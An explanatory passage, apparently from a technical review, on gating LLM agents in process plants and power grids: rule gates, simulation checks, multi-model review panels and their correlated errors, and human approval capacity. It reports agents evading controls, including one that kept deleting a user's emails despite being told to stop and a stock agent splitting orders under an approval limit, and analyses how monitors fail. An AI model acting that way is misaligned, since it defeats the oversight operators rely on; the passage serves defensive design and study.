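Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested the gate on 60,000 synthetic cases from five fields, including healthcare, finance and software engineering. It gave the expected verdict in 98.9% of cases and never allowed a request that it should have stopped. This shows little more than that the software works as designed, because the expected verdicts followed the same principles as the gate. Removing one control at a time was more informative. Wrongly allowed requests rose to 28.7% of all cases without the evidence check, 21.2% without priority for denials and 12.8% without the rule for unknown actions.

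A smaller test used an independent answer key from two people, who separately judged 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on all of them. VeriWeave matched their verdict in 80% of cases, and Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight language model, matched it in 97.3%. Neither wrongly allowed a request. Of the 80 requests the people would have allowed, VeriWeave sent 30 to review, and these were its only errors. Two established policy engines, OPA and Cedar, made the same number of errors of the same kind when they ran equivalent rules. The errors therefore came from overly cautious rules, which the software applied correctly. Gemma sent three requests to review that the people would have denied.

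### ADMITBench and its gates

Misra, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *ADMITBench*, adapted this kind of check to process plants. An agent has to submit its proposal as a structured record, which then goes through five gates:

| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| T0 | The record is complete and valid |
| T1 | The evidence exists, is current and fits the state of the plant |
| T2 | The record addresses the hazard that matters for this decision |
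| T3 | The agent's authority, the procedures and the operating conditions permit the action |
| T4 | The predicted physical consequences are acceptable |

Only a proposal that passes all five gates gets a score. The score ranges from 0 to 1, with weights of 0.15 for evidence, 0.15 for understanding of the hazard, 0.20 for admissibility, 0.30 for consequences and 0.20 for usefulness. Without the gates, an action that scored zero for admissibility and full marks for everything else would get 0.80, and might outrank a mediocre but permitted one.

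ADMITBench also separates the diagnosis from the action. An agent may correctly identify a cooling failure and then propose an action it has no authority to take. It may also be unsure of the cause and sensibly ask for an inspection, so "verify", "hold" and "escalate" all count as valid actions. The first release covers a stirred reactor and a distillation column. In one of the column cases, the agent must escalate because it lacks the authority to act.

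The August 2026 report on ADMITBench contains no results for any language model. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026), a November paper by two of the same researchers, tested four small language models with five kinds of check on a simulated chemical plant. The plant had a reactor, a distillation column and 11 independent safety functions, and faced 20 fault scenarios. With no agent, it stopped in 18 of them. The table gives the number of scenarios in which it stopped when agents made decisions in response to new alarms or faults.

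| Check before acting | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid command only | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Second call to the same model | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Simulation | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT gates T0–T3 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| ADMIT gates T0–T4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

For the three larger models, the gates made almost no consistent difference. Vyas and Mercangöz ran each combination only once, so a gap of one or two stops could be chance. Llama's large improvement came from four scenarios where a pump failed. The model did nothing without the gates, but with T0–T3 it started the spare pump within 2.5 minutes. Filling in the structured record, or the feedback after a rejection, may have prompted it to act. The improvement is therefore little evidence of how well the gates stop harmful actions. In a separate test of this, the gates blocked 12 of 20 deliberately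 inadmissible proposals.

### Simulating an action before carrying it out

Predicting what a valve movement will do to a column downstream takes more than rules about authority and procedure. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes symbolic checks, such as whether the named actuator exists, from checks that copy the plant's state into a digital twin and simulate the action there. The software can reject an action that leads to an unsafe state. In *From Detection to Action* (2026), a rejected proposal goes back for revision before anything reaches the plant. For a slow change, the tutorial recommends comparing the real process with the prediction while the change is under way.

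Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested this approach on a standard model of a small power grid with 14 connection points. A random generator stood in for a compromised agent and made 421 unsafe proposals in 500 trials. A command-format check let through all 421, and a filter for suspicious text let through 210. The simulation check let through none and typically took less than a millisecond.

The design guaranteed the perfect score, because Rafy used the same grid model to decide which actions were unsafe and to check them. He therefore also tested the check with wrong information. When the real loads differed from the measured ones by up to 20%, it accepted 5.63% of unsafe actions. When the power lines could carry 20% less than the model assumed, it accepted 30.09%. With only a 5% error in the line ratings (the assumed capacities), it still accepted 10.24%. Errors in the ratings had a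 larger effect because they were all in the same direction, while random errors in the loads partly cancelled out. An operator can add a safety margin to the ratings, but the check will then refuse some safe actions. Rafy's model also leaves out voltage limits and cascading failures, so it can't detect actions that exceed those limits or cause such failures.

Simulating a chemical plant takes much longer. Vyas and Mercangöz paused the simulated plant while the agents and checks ran, but a real plant keeps going. With the simulation check, each decision took Mistral an average of 405 seconds on their hardware. In the fastest scenario, an unattended plant stopped about 414 seconds after the fault, and the agent would have needed part of that time to detect the problem. Their simulations also covered only the next 30 minutes, used an exact copy of the plant and assumed perfect knowledge of its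 state.

### Repairing a plant that is already outside its limits

Most of these checks are designed to keep a safe plant safe. If a reactor's temperature and pressure are both too high, reducing the heat may correct the temperature but leave the pressure above its limit. A gate that accepts only fully safe end states would reject that step. If no single action corrects both, the gate rejects every action and the plant stays in danger.

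Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SiLR*, studied this problem in a simulated power grid with overloaded lines. Their gate simulates each proposal and accepts it if it meets two conditions. It must not overload any new line, and it must not make any existing overload worse, apart from a small tolerance. If *S* is the set of overloaded lines and σᵢ is the size of the overload on line *i*, a step from the old state to the new one must satisfy:

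*S*(new) ⊆ *S*(old), and σᵢ(new) ≤ max(1.05 σᵢ(old), σᵢ(old) + 0.001) for every line *i* in *S*(old)

They compared this gate with three simpler ones on 24 scenarios that needed more than one action, running each scenario five times with the language model Qwen3-14B:

| What the gate accepts | Recoveries in 120 runs |
|---|---|
| Only steps that end all overloads | 0 |
| Steps that do not raise the total overload by more than 5% | 96 |
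| Steps that overload no new line | 113 |
| Steps that overload no new line and worsen no existing overload | 120 |

In a closer study of three scenarios, the grid recovered in all 21 runs with SiLR's gate, in 9 with the best gate based on total overload, and in none with the gate that required a fully safe result.

A gate based on total overload can accept an action that puts one line in much greater danger. For example, if an action changes the overloads on two lines from 10 each to 19 and 0.1, the total falls from 20 to 19.1. Accepting a step also ends the agent's search for a better one, so the gate can accept the first small improvement and lead the grid into a state from which the agent makes no further progress. In one scenario, Zhou and colleagues gave such a state to a conventional optimiser, which cleared every overload, showing that the grid was still repairable.

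The rule against worsening existing overloads added little to the recovery rate, but it matters for safety. In a larger set of 42,410 unsafe actions on grids with both voltage and line problems, the gate that banned only new violations accepted 63.2%, while SiLR's full rule accepted none.

This guarantee depends on an accurate simulation. The 5% tolerance also applies to each step separately, so it can accumulate. After the eight steps allowed in the tests, an overload could have grown by almost 48% (1.05⁸ ≈ 1.48). The rule doesn't ensure recovery either, because the agent still has to propose useful steps. In a second test on building batteries, one model recovered in only 10 of 15 runs, even though the gate accepted all its proposals in the scenario where it failed.

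Some repairs require temporarily making something else worse, for example by sending gas from an overpressured vessel to a flare that is already near its limit. SiLR's rule would block that step if it pushed the flare over the limit. Zhou and colleagues found a safe order of steps for all 689 repairable grid states they checked that had two kinds of violation, but a chemical plant may not always have a safe order.

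### Missing rules, conflicting rules and permitted harm

Sending unknown actions to review protects against new kinds of commands, but not against a familiar command in a situation that nobody foresaw. A rule that normally permits a setpoint change still permits it if the tank contains a new chemical that decomposes at 83 °C. The formal guarantee of Palumbo and colleagues explicitly excludes unsafe actions that the policy permits.

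Tests of rule systems can easily miss this problem. With AgentSpec's rules in place, a simulated household robot carried out none of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, and its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But Wang and colleagues had written those rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the test. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules from a few examples, about 96% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards.

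*Think Before You Act* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from this weakness and argues for building governance into the agent's own reasoning. An agent that understands a rule's purpose can apply the rule to cases its author never considered. In one of the paper's tests, an agent refused to contact an unverified supplier even though no rule covered that exact request. This is a good reason to explain the rules to the agent as well as enforcing them in code, but the agent's reasoning still shouldn't overrule a denial, because prompt injection can change that reasoning.

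When rules conflict, giving priority to denials produces a consistent answer, but it may be the wrong one. Suppose one rule requires the agent to vent a tank when its pressure is high, and another forbids venting while people are working nearby. The prohibition takes priority, so the agent doesn't vent the tank and the pressure keeps rising. Engineers have to find such conflicts in advance and decide what should happen. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues suggest running saved cases through any new set of rules before using it, to see which verdicts would change. This will catch a conflict only if a saved case contains it.

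An action can also break no rule and still do harm. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a drum that collects condensed liquid began to leak. An agent whose commands were checked only for validity lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the permitted range. This drained the drum faster, and the plant stopped about 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes with no agent. Describing the situation in the prompt didn't reliably help. In several later trials, models given such a description still kept proposing to pump more liquid out of a draining drum. The simulation check selected a different response to the leak, cutting the plant's feed rate and raising a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended.

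Harm can also build up over many permitted steps. When a hydrogen vent in the same plant lost capacity, an agent without a consequence check repeatedly cut the feed rate and changed the pressure setpoint. These changes emptied a drum in another part of the process, which stopped the plant almost four hours after the fault began, even though the vent was working again by then.

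## Consensus: requiring several checkers to agree

The agent that drained the leaking drum sent a valid command with a permitted value. A reviewer who knew about the leak might still have stopped the command by asking whether this was a good time to lower the level. Consensus puts such questions to several checkers. The word also has older meanings in computing and plant safety, but the guarantees associated with those meanings don't apply to a panel of language models.

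### Copying commands, comparing sensors and judging changes

In distributed computing, consensus means that several computers agree on the order of events. A plant might run three copies of its supervisory server to keep running if one fails. If one copy processed "set 84 °C" before "set 80 °C" and another processed them in the reverse order, the copies would end up with different setpoints. Protocols such as Paxos and Raft prevent this even if some of the machines crash. Byzantine fault tolerance also covers machines that send false or contradictory messages. According to *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026), a fully connected group of N machines, of which B misbehave, can guarantee agreement only if N ≥ 3B + 1, so tolerating one misbehaving machine requires a group of at least four.

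None of these protocols checks whether a command is sensible. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of an agent that needs to free disk space and finds a folder named "/backups/active/". The agent concludes that the folder is safe to empty, but the folder holds the database's only usable restore points. The delete command is well formed and the agent has permission to send it, so every copy of the system would carry it out. In the same way, a setpoint of 120 °C would reach all three supervisory servers whether or not it was sensible.

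Plants have long used another kind of agreement, redundant voting. For example, three sensors measure the same temperature, and the safety logic shuts off the heat if at least two read above the limit. One faulty sensor cannot cause or prevent a shutdown on its own.

AI reviewers judging whether a change is wise have a harder job than sensors measuring the tank's temperature. The tank has one true temperature, and each sensor measures it separately. Whether to raise the setpoint depends on goals and predictions, and the reviewers often read the same evidence. Van Schalkwyk's second validation layer requires several agents to agree on this kind of judgment before a recommendation passes.

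### What a majority vote is worth

Suppose each of three sensors has a probability *p* = 1% of being wrong about whether the tank is over its limit, and their errors are independent. The majority is wrong if two or three sensors are wrong at once:

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 0.03%

If three sensors are each wrong 1% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong about 0.03% of the time, which is more than 30 times better than a single sensor. The improvement is smaller if a tenth of each sensor's errors have a cause that affects all three, such as a calibration instrument that was itself out of adjustment. Engineers call this common-cause failure and measure it with the beta factor, which *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines as the conditional probability that a common cause makes the other channels fail too. With a beta factor of 0.1, all three sensors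 are wrong together 0.1% of the time, and voting can't help. The remaining errors, at 0.9% per sensor, produce a wrong majority about 0.02% of the time. The total is about 0.12%, four times the figure for independent sensors.

Most of the remaining error comes from the shared cause, so extra sensors of the same kind would barely reduce it. Even a hundred would leave the error rate at 0.1%. A second calibration instrument would reduce it more.

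A gate could also require unanimous approval, which makes unsafe approvals rarer but blocks more good changes. If three independent reviewers each wrongly reject 5% of safe changes, a majority rule blocks 0.7% of them and a unanimity rule blocks 14%. Unanimity does not protect against a shared error either, because all the reviewers would approve the same unsafe change.

### Semantic Quorum Assurance

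He and Yu designed Semantic Quorum Assurance (SQA) for agents that manage cloud computing systems. A quorum is the set of reviewers whose votes decide a proposal. Applied to the tank, the procedure would run as follows:

1. The agent submits a contract that states the exact change (raise the setpoint from 80 to 84 °C) and the conditions that must still hold afterwards, such as a pressure below 8 bar. It attaches signed evidence of what it observed, which tools it used and why it wants the change.
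2. The control software scores how serious a mistake would be. A higher score means more reviewers and a stricter limit on how far their past errors may overlap.
3. A fixed procedure picks the reviewers from a register. It favours those with the most authority on the subject and requires a mix of model families and roles, such as security auditor or recovery specialist. If no suitable panel exists, the software rejects the change or escalates it.
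4. Each reviewer works in a sealed environment with a read-only snapshot of the system and no means of changing anything.
5. Each reviewer votes for or against. Its signature covers the vote, the reason, a confidence score, and hashes of the contract and the evidence. The confidence score reflects the reviewer's track record, because a model's own claim to be 99% sure is unreliable.
6. The software multiplies each approving reviewer's authority by its confidence and adds up the results. The total must reach a threshold that rises with the seriousness of the change. A confident rejection from a reviewer in a critical role vetoes the change regardless of the total.
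7. The execution gate repeats the selection of reviewers, checks the signatures and hashes, and confirms that no other change has gone through since the vote. Only then does it act.

The repeated selection in step 7 prevents a compromised vote counter from substituting a panel that is more likely to approve. The check for other changes prevents anyone from reusing an old approval. This check relies on a number that increases whenever the gate carries out a change, which suits a cloud system better than a plant. A tank can heat up without anyone issuing a command while the reviewers deliberate, so a plant's gate would also need to take fresh readings.

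The score in step 2 is:

*R* = 1 − (1 − *R*_base)(1 − η*U*), where *R*_base = max(*B*·*P*, γ*I*, λ*Data*)

*B* is the share of the system that the change affects, *P* the level of privilege it needs, *I* how irreversible it is and *Data* how sensitive the data is. *U* measures how stale or incomplete the evidence is. All of these range from 0 to 1, as do the weights γ, λ and η, which the operator sets.

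For the tank, an engineer might choose *B* = 0.3, *P* = 0.5, *I* = 0.6 (a ruined batch) and *Data* = 0.1, with γ and λ both 1. The three candidates for *R*_base are then 0.15, 0.6 and 0.1, so *R*_base is 0.6, the largest. If half the evidence is missing (*U* = 0.5) and η = 0.4, the score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, compared with 0.60 if the evidence were complete.

Taking the maximum prevents several low values from hiding one high value, as they could in an average. But the formula has no term for injury or physical damage, and a plant would have to add one. Multiplying *B* by *P* is also risky in a plant, because an ordinary operator's command needs little privilege but can affect a whole unit.

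### Results of the SQA test

He and Yu tested their own design on synthetic cloud scenarios, not on a physical plant. They generated 500 scenarios from templates, covering databases, access permissions, network security and Kubernetes, a system for running software on many machines. They used 100 to tune the design and 400 to test it. The main results leave out 30 of the 400 because the right answer was ambiguous. He and Yu ran each of the other 370 five times.

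| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed policy rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| The proposing agent reviews its own change | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Several reviewers using the same model | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Full SQA design | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The last figure corresponds to about two approvals in 600 unsafe trials, with a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 0.8%. The policy rules did worst partly because they received only the structured request, not the evidence behind it.

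The same-model panel did no better than an agent checking its own work. However, all its reviewers used a compact model, while the full design could also use two frontier models and a model specialised in code. Some of the gap between the panel and the full design may therefore come from better reviewers rather than diversity.

He and Yu also removed one feature at a time. Unsafe approvals rose to 2.1% without confidence weighting, 3.7% without vetoes and 6.9% without the diversity requirement. When all reviewers had a generic role instead of a specialised one, unsafe approvals rose to 14.8% and the reviewers wrongly rejected 15.1% of safe changes. Specific instructions about what to look for seem to matter a great deal.

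He and Yu also resampled the recorded verdicts to simulate different levels of correlation between the reviewers' errors. The full design approved 0.1% of unsafe changes with no correlation, 0.8% at a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% at 0.75 and 8.4% with full correlation.

Reviews took a median of 1.45 seconds with two reviewers and 4.12 seconds with seven. That is fast enough for changing the setpoint on a large tank that responds slowly, but far too slow for the control loop that keeps the tank at that setpoint. A high-risk review cost about $0.08. The comparison with human review relies on assumed waiting times.

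### How often language models make the same mistake

A plant could expect results close to 0.3% only if its reviewers rarely shared errors, and independent measurements suggest that language models often share them. Yang gave LLM judges 1,119 labelled agent actions, 560 of which they should have blocked. Two judges each missed 10.5% of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed 1.1% of the 560, but both missed 5.2%. When one judge missed a dangerous action, the other missed it about half the time, which corresponds to a beta factor near 0.5. Yang's test did not include an attacker who adapts to the judges, and such an attacker would look for actions that both miss.

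Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim. If they wrongly accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the rate is:

*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Two checkers that each accept 10% of false claims will both accept the same false claim 1% of the time if their errors are uncorrelated, and 4.2% of the time if the correlation is 0.36. Gorbett and colleagues found that average correlation between models of the same family when they used simple classifiers to read the models' internal activity. Between families the average was 0.26, which would lower the joint rate to 3.3%. Improving both checkers so that each accepts 8% of false claims would also give 3.3%, even with the correlation still at 0.36.

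The measured benefit was even smaller. Across 15 open-weight models, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, mixed-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. Buying a second reviewer from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee a more reliable panel, especially if that reviewer is weaker.

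Larger panels run into the same limit. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent votes:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 for *k* = 9

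The value cannot exceed about 2.6, however many such models join the panel. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best member beat the panel. When all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. Kohli found that shared difficulty explained only a small part of the shortfall, although the questions were often ambiguous even to people.

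*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result for 15 models on legal questions. The majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the others tended to choose the same wrong answer, so that answer often won the vote.

More capable models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between forecasts by models from three companies, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

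SQA limits the correlation between each pair of reviewers, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that panels with the same individual error rates and pairwise correlations can still differ in how often all their members fail together. Chen tested 67 language models on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on the same 5.2% of the problems. A common statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.3%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, but He and Yu's correlation test used the same type of statistical model, so their figures for partly correlated reviewers may be too optimistic. He and Yu acknowledge that pairwise estimates can miss failures shared by three or more reviewers.

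### Making reviewers more independent

Reviewers should vote before they see one another's votes. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, warn of conformity bias, in which agents repeat and strengthen one agent's error until the group seems confident of something no member was originally sure about. SQA's sealed environments reduce this risk, but they don't prevent what Reid and colleagues call monoculture collapse, in which agents built on similar models fail on the same input without communicating.

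Checkers can also fail together because they rely on the same evidence. If the tank's only thermometer reads 8 °C low, seven competent reviewers may all approve more heat. A second thermometer would help more than an eighth reviewer, and so might a physical test or a simulation that doesn't take its starting values from the faulty thermometer. In *Refute-or-Promote* (2026), a project that used LLM agents to find software vulnerabilities, more than 80 agents endorsed a nonexistent flaw that a single test refuted.

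An operator can also detect some shared errors without knowing the right answer. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge pairs of opposite statements, of which exactly one was true. For the tank, these might be "this change will keep the pressure below 8 bar" and "this change will take the pressure to 8 bar or above". If two reviewers each accept both statements, they have both accepted the false one. The method misses reviewers that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, so finding no shared errors this way doesn't show that the panel is reliable.

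### When the agents want different things

So far, all the reviewers have judged whether a change is safe. A plant may also give separate agents responsibility for safety, output and cost, and let them negotiate a setpoint. Researchers are already building similar factories. In *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), agents control the modules of a production system and coordinate by exchanging messages.

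In *Agentic Workflows for Resolving Conflict Over Shared Resources*, Poudel, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) tested negotiation between AI agents on a simulated power network at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US. During an hour of high electricity prices, a cost agent proposed running the diesel generators and discharging the batteries, while a resilience agent proposed saving the fuel and charging the batteries. The agents bargained directly, negotiated through a mediator agent, or sent their proposals to a fixed formula. The formula took a weighted average of the proposals, with more weight for an agent that had moved towards the last compromise.

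Over 20 trials of each method, all three gave both agents better results on average than splitting the difference between their opening positions. Direct bargaining came closest to outcomes that could not be improved for one agent without harming the other, but its results were less consistent and less fair than those of the mediator or the formula.

In one run with the formula, the resilience agent made smaller and smaller concessions and would not accept any battery discharge. The agents had not agreed after ten rounds, so the software imposed the last weighted average. Averaging was reasonable on the simulated network, where any average of two permitted settings is also permitted. But a reactor may be safe at 80 °C and at 90 °C and unstable in between, so an average of 85 °C would be worse than either proposal.

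Like a weighted score, averaging can let gains elsewhere outweigh a breach of a hard limit. The manifesto's Law 9 avoids this by ranking the safety authority above the production agents. Negotiation then only settles matters like cost and output, within the range the safety authority allows.

Agents with conflicting targets may also get around each other's controls. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical retailer where one agent tries to keep products in stock and another tries to limit the cash tied up in them. When the cash agent requires approval for orders above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both agents can meet their targets while the company loses money.

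### Deadlock and failure to agree

Agents can also block each other without disagreeing. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tests this with a classic puzzle in which five diners share five forks and each needs two to eat. If everyone picks up the fork on their left, nobody can pick up a second one. Two plant agents that each need steam and cooling water could get stuck in the same way if one reserved the steam supply and the other reserved the cooling water.

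When the agents acted at the same time without communicating, five language models deadlocked in 25% to 90% of runs, while agents choosing at random did so in 13%. One round of messages barely helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the highest rate, but three rounds eliminated its deadlocks in 20 runs. An instruction telling some agents to start with the right fork and others with the left also eliminated them. An engineer can build such an ordering rule into the software that allocates the steam and water, so that the order doesn't depend on the agents following instructions.

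Some groups of agents have trouble agreeing even when nothing is at stake. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on any number that one of them had initially proposed. Without a saboteur, only 41.6% of runs succeeded overall, with 67.4% for the larger of two small Qwen3 models and 15.8% for the smaller. Most failures were timeouts. Merely warning the larger model that saboteurs might be present lowered its success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* also found that LLM agents could fail to agree even when N was well above 3B + 1, because that condition guarantees only that a suitable algorithm exists, and prompted agents don't necessarily follow one.

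Other models do much better on a simpler task. In *Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (2026), agents had to resolve conflicts over who would take which goal without discussion. Two Gemma 4 models agreed in 96.6% and 99.0% of conflicts, and three other models exceeded 90%. But agreement didn't ensure that the models had ranked the options well.

*Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) points out that agents may also happen to agree at one moment and diverge again as they continue to reason. A gate that acts the first time all the agents output "84 °C" might be acting on a temporary agreement. It is safer to collect one signed vote from each agent on a fixed proposal, as SQA does, and to count the votes in ordinary software.

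The designer must also decide in advance what happens when the vote fails or time runs out. The design in *From Detection to Action* limits how long its agents can take and switches to a safety fallback if they find no acceptable plan. For the tank, the default could be to leave the setpoint at 80 °C, since a cold tank is usually only a nuisance. During a pressure rise, leaving everything unchanged could be the most dangerous choice, so the default should be to move to the safe state automatically. If the process is slow enough, the gate can refer the disagreement to a person, with the votes and the reasons for them.

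## Human review: who approves, when, and how well

A shift engineer who receives a disputed request about the tank can do things no AI reviewer can, such as phone the technician standing beside it. But the engineer may also be dealing with an alarm elsewhere and have five more requests waiting. The protection human review gives depends on when the reviewer gets involved, what they can find out and how much other work they have.

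### Before, during and after the action

Human review takes three forms. In *approval before action*, the gate holds a proposed change until a person accepts it. In *supervision*, the agent acts without prior approval while a person watches and can interrupt. In *review afterwards*, a person examines completed actions and can reverse them or change what the agent may do next.

| Form | Suitable for | Main weakness |
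|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | Changes that are hard to undo and can wait, such as heating a reactor | With too many requests, people approve without checking |
| Supervision | Changes that take effect slowly, such as warming a large tank | The person has to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out |
| Review afterwards | Small, frequent changes that are easy to reverse, such as trimming a fan's speed | The harm may already have happened |

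All three require time, information, competence, authority and a working way to stop the system. A supervisor has to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before harm occurs. If these steps take ten minutes, supervision can protect a tank that takes half an hour to reach a dangerous pressure, but not a small reactor that takes three minutes. The reactor needs an automatic shutdown, however skilled the supervisor is.

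The reviewer also needs readings that don't come through the agent, enough knowledge of the process to predict what the change will do, and the authority to refuse it without asking a production manager first. A refusal must also cover other ways of getting the same result. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permission requests, notes that agents are built to look for another path after a refusal. If an engineer refuses a higher setpoint, the agent might try to warm the tank by heating its feed instead. The gate should therefore record both the command and the purpose that the engineer refused.

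*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who instructed an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. A plant's stop control should cut off the agent's access at the gate, so that stopping the agent does not depend on its obedience. The control also has to leave the equipment in a condition that engineers chose in advance, even if it interrupts a sequence.

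*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 122 studies of accountability for LLM applications and found that the literature calls for human oversight without specifying who reviews, on what evidence and with what authority to overrule.

### How many requests one person can handle

Suppose a plant's agents make 40 requests an hour and each takes three minutes to review. That is 120 minutes of work every hour, which would fully occupy two people. In practice the plant would need more reviewers, because requests arrive unevenly and a fully occupied team can't catch up after a busy spell. Keeping each reviewer busy for no more than 60% of the time would take four people. If only the riskiest tenth of requests went to a person, the work would fall to four requests an hour, or 12 minutes.

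Those 12 minutes come on top of control-room operators' existing work, which *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes as monitoring the process, handling alarms, diagnosing faults and carrying out control actions. The most established guide to how many interruptions operators can take comes from alarm management. The usual benchmark, found in both the ISA-18.2 standard and the EEMUA 191 guide, is an average of about one alarm per operator every ten minutes. The most a person can manage is about two every ten minutes, or 12 an hour. Forty review requests an hour is more than three times that maximum. Four an hour would fit if ordinary alarms stayed below about eight. Even four may be too many, since a review request may need three minutes of thought, while many alarms need only a quick response.

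Averages also hide peaks in workload, because a fault can set off a burst of alarms just as agents trying to fix it send a burst of requests. *Identifying NPP operator stressors using grounded theory*, a study of nuclear power plant operators, warns that frequent false alarms can lead operators to overlook critical ones. A stream of trivial review requests could likewise lead reviewers to overlook important ones.

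Some remedies for excess alarms would also work for approval requests. Engineers group alarms that often occur together, add short delays so that a fluctuating reading doesn't trigger repeated alarms, and set different thresholds for different operating modes. *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* cites an analysis of a three-day flood of alarms in which two main alarms would have been enough. An approval gate could similarly combine six related valve changes into one plan, and hold back a repeated request if nothing has changed since the last refusal.

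Sending more cases to a person can make a plant less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a reviewer with one that refers five hundred, and concludes that the second can lead to worse outcomes because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. This result comes from a model of reviewer fatigue, not an experiment with people, but simple arithmetic shows how it can happen. If the guard refers a share *r* of harmful requests and the reviewer stops a share *c* of those, review stops *r* × *c* of all harmful requests. For example, if the guard refers 90% of them and a fresh reviewer stops 60% of those, review stops 54% overall. If the guard refers all of them and a tired reviewer stops 40%, the overall figure falls to 40%.

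### Choosing which cases a person sees

A plant where people review only one request in ten depends on how those requests are chosen. A language model making that choice may recognise a risk and still not refer the case to a person. In *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026) found an extreme example of this and designed a remedy they call floor-safety.

The test covered staff onboarding rather than plant operations. A model had to assign each new employee to one of three levels of control, from least to most cautious: standard, enhanced or human approval. Company policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was also a manager or contractor. A contact-centre company supplied the 166 synthetic employee profiles and judged them realistic. Of these, 43 required human approval.

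The models were not given the policy. Qwen2.5, a small open-weight model, assigned all 43 sensitive cases to "enhanced" and referred none to a person. Its overall accuracy was still 74%, because most employees didn't need human approval. Llama 3.1, a model of similar size, referred all 43 cases to a person but also referred 10 employees who didn't need human approval.

The remedy is a few lines of ordinary software outside the model. It calculates the minimum level that the policy requires, the floor, and compares it with the model's choice:

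final level = the more cautious of (model's choice, policy floor)

If the model returns an invalid answer, the software uses a fixed rule that also respects the floor. If several policies apply, the strictest one sets the floor. The final level therefore never falls below what policy requires, whatever the model proposes. A plant could use the same scheme with levels such as "automatic", "AI panel" and "human approval", and set the floor from the equipment's hazard class or the status of its relief valve.

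With the floor in place, both models referred all 43 cases. As Pacella and colleagues acknowledge, this follows from the design, since the same policy supplied both the floor and the correct answers. A fixed rule with no model would have done equally well on this decision. The useful finding is how badly a model can route cases without a floor.

The floor added no unnecessary referrals to a person, but it can't remove any either, because it can only make a decision more cautious. With the floor, Llama still referred eight cases unnecessarily, so 51 cases went to a person instead of 43. At a plant with 40 requests an hour and the same proportions, the policy alone would require about 31 minutes of review an hour, and Llama's extra referrals would raise this to about 37 minutes.

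The guarantee depends on correct inputs and a correct policy. It does not cover corrupted records, missing rules, prompt injection or misuse of tools after the routing decision. If a maintenance database wrongly lists the tank's relief valve as working, the software will calculate a floor that is too low and the engineer will never see the case.

If the gate fails to refer a case that needs review, nobody may notice. Stein (2026) warns in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* that reviewers in nuclear safety can treat silence from an AI system as evidence that nothing is wrong, when the system may simply be unable to detect the problem. A plant can check for missed cases by having people review a random sample of those the gate did not refer. If they examine 300 and find none that needed review, the true rate of missed cases is probably below 1%. At two sampled cases an hour, this would take about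 a week of continuous operation.

### How often reviewers miss mistakes

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier research on two kinds of error that people make when overseeing automation. They make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, and errors of omission when they miss a problem that the system didn't flag. Both can result from automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated system.

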